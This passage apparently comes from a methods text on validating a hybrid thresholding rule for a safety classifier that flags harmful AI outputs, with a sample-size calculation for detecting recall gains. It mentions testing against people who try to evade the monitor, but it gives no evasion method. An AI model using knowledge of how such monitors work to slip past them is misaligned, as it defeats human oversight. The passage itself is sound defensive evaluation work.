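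Before adopting the hybrid, a developer should compare it with well-tuned separate thresholds on real responses, at the same overall false-alarm rate. The separate thresholds should divide the allowed false alarms unequally among categories if that improves their results, since beating an equal split would prove little. Recall in the protected categories should not fall, and the gain should hold in a later month of traffic and in each major language. If the reason for the change is evasion, the test should also include people who know how the new rule works and try to get past it.

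The smaller the expected gain, the more data this takes. Suppose that, of all harmful outputs, 10% are caught only by the hybrid and 5% only by separate thresholds. An 80% chance of detecting that five-point gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about 470 harmful outputs. With 25% and 5%, about 60 would be enough. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a sample needs about 470,000 outputs to include 470 harmful ones, but people need to label only those on which the two rules disagree. Each rule flags about 1% of harmless outputs, so the rules would disagree on at most about 9,500 outputs.
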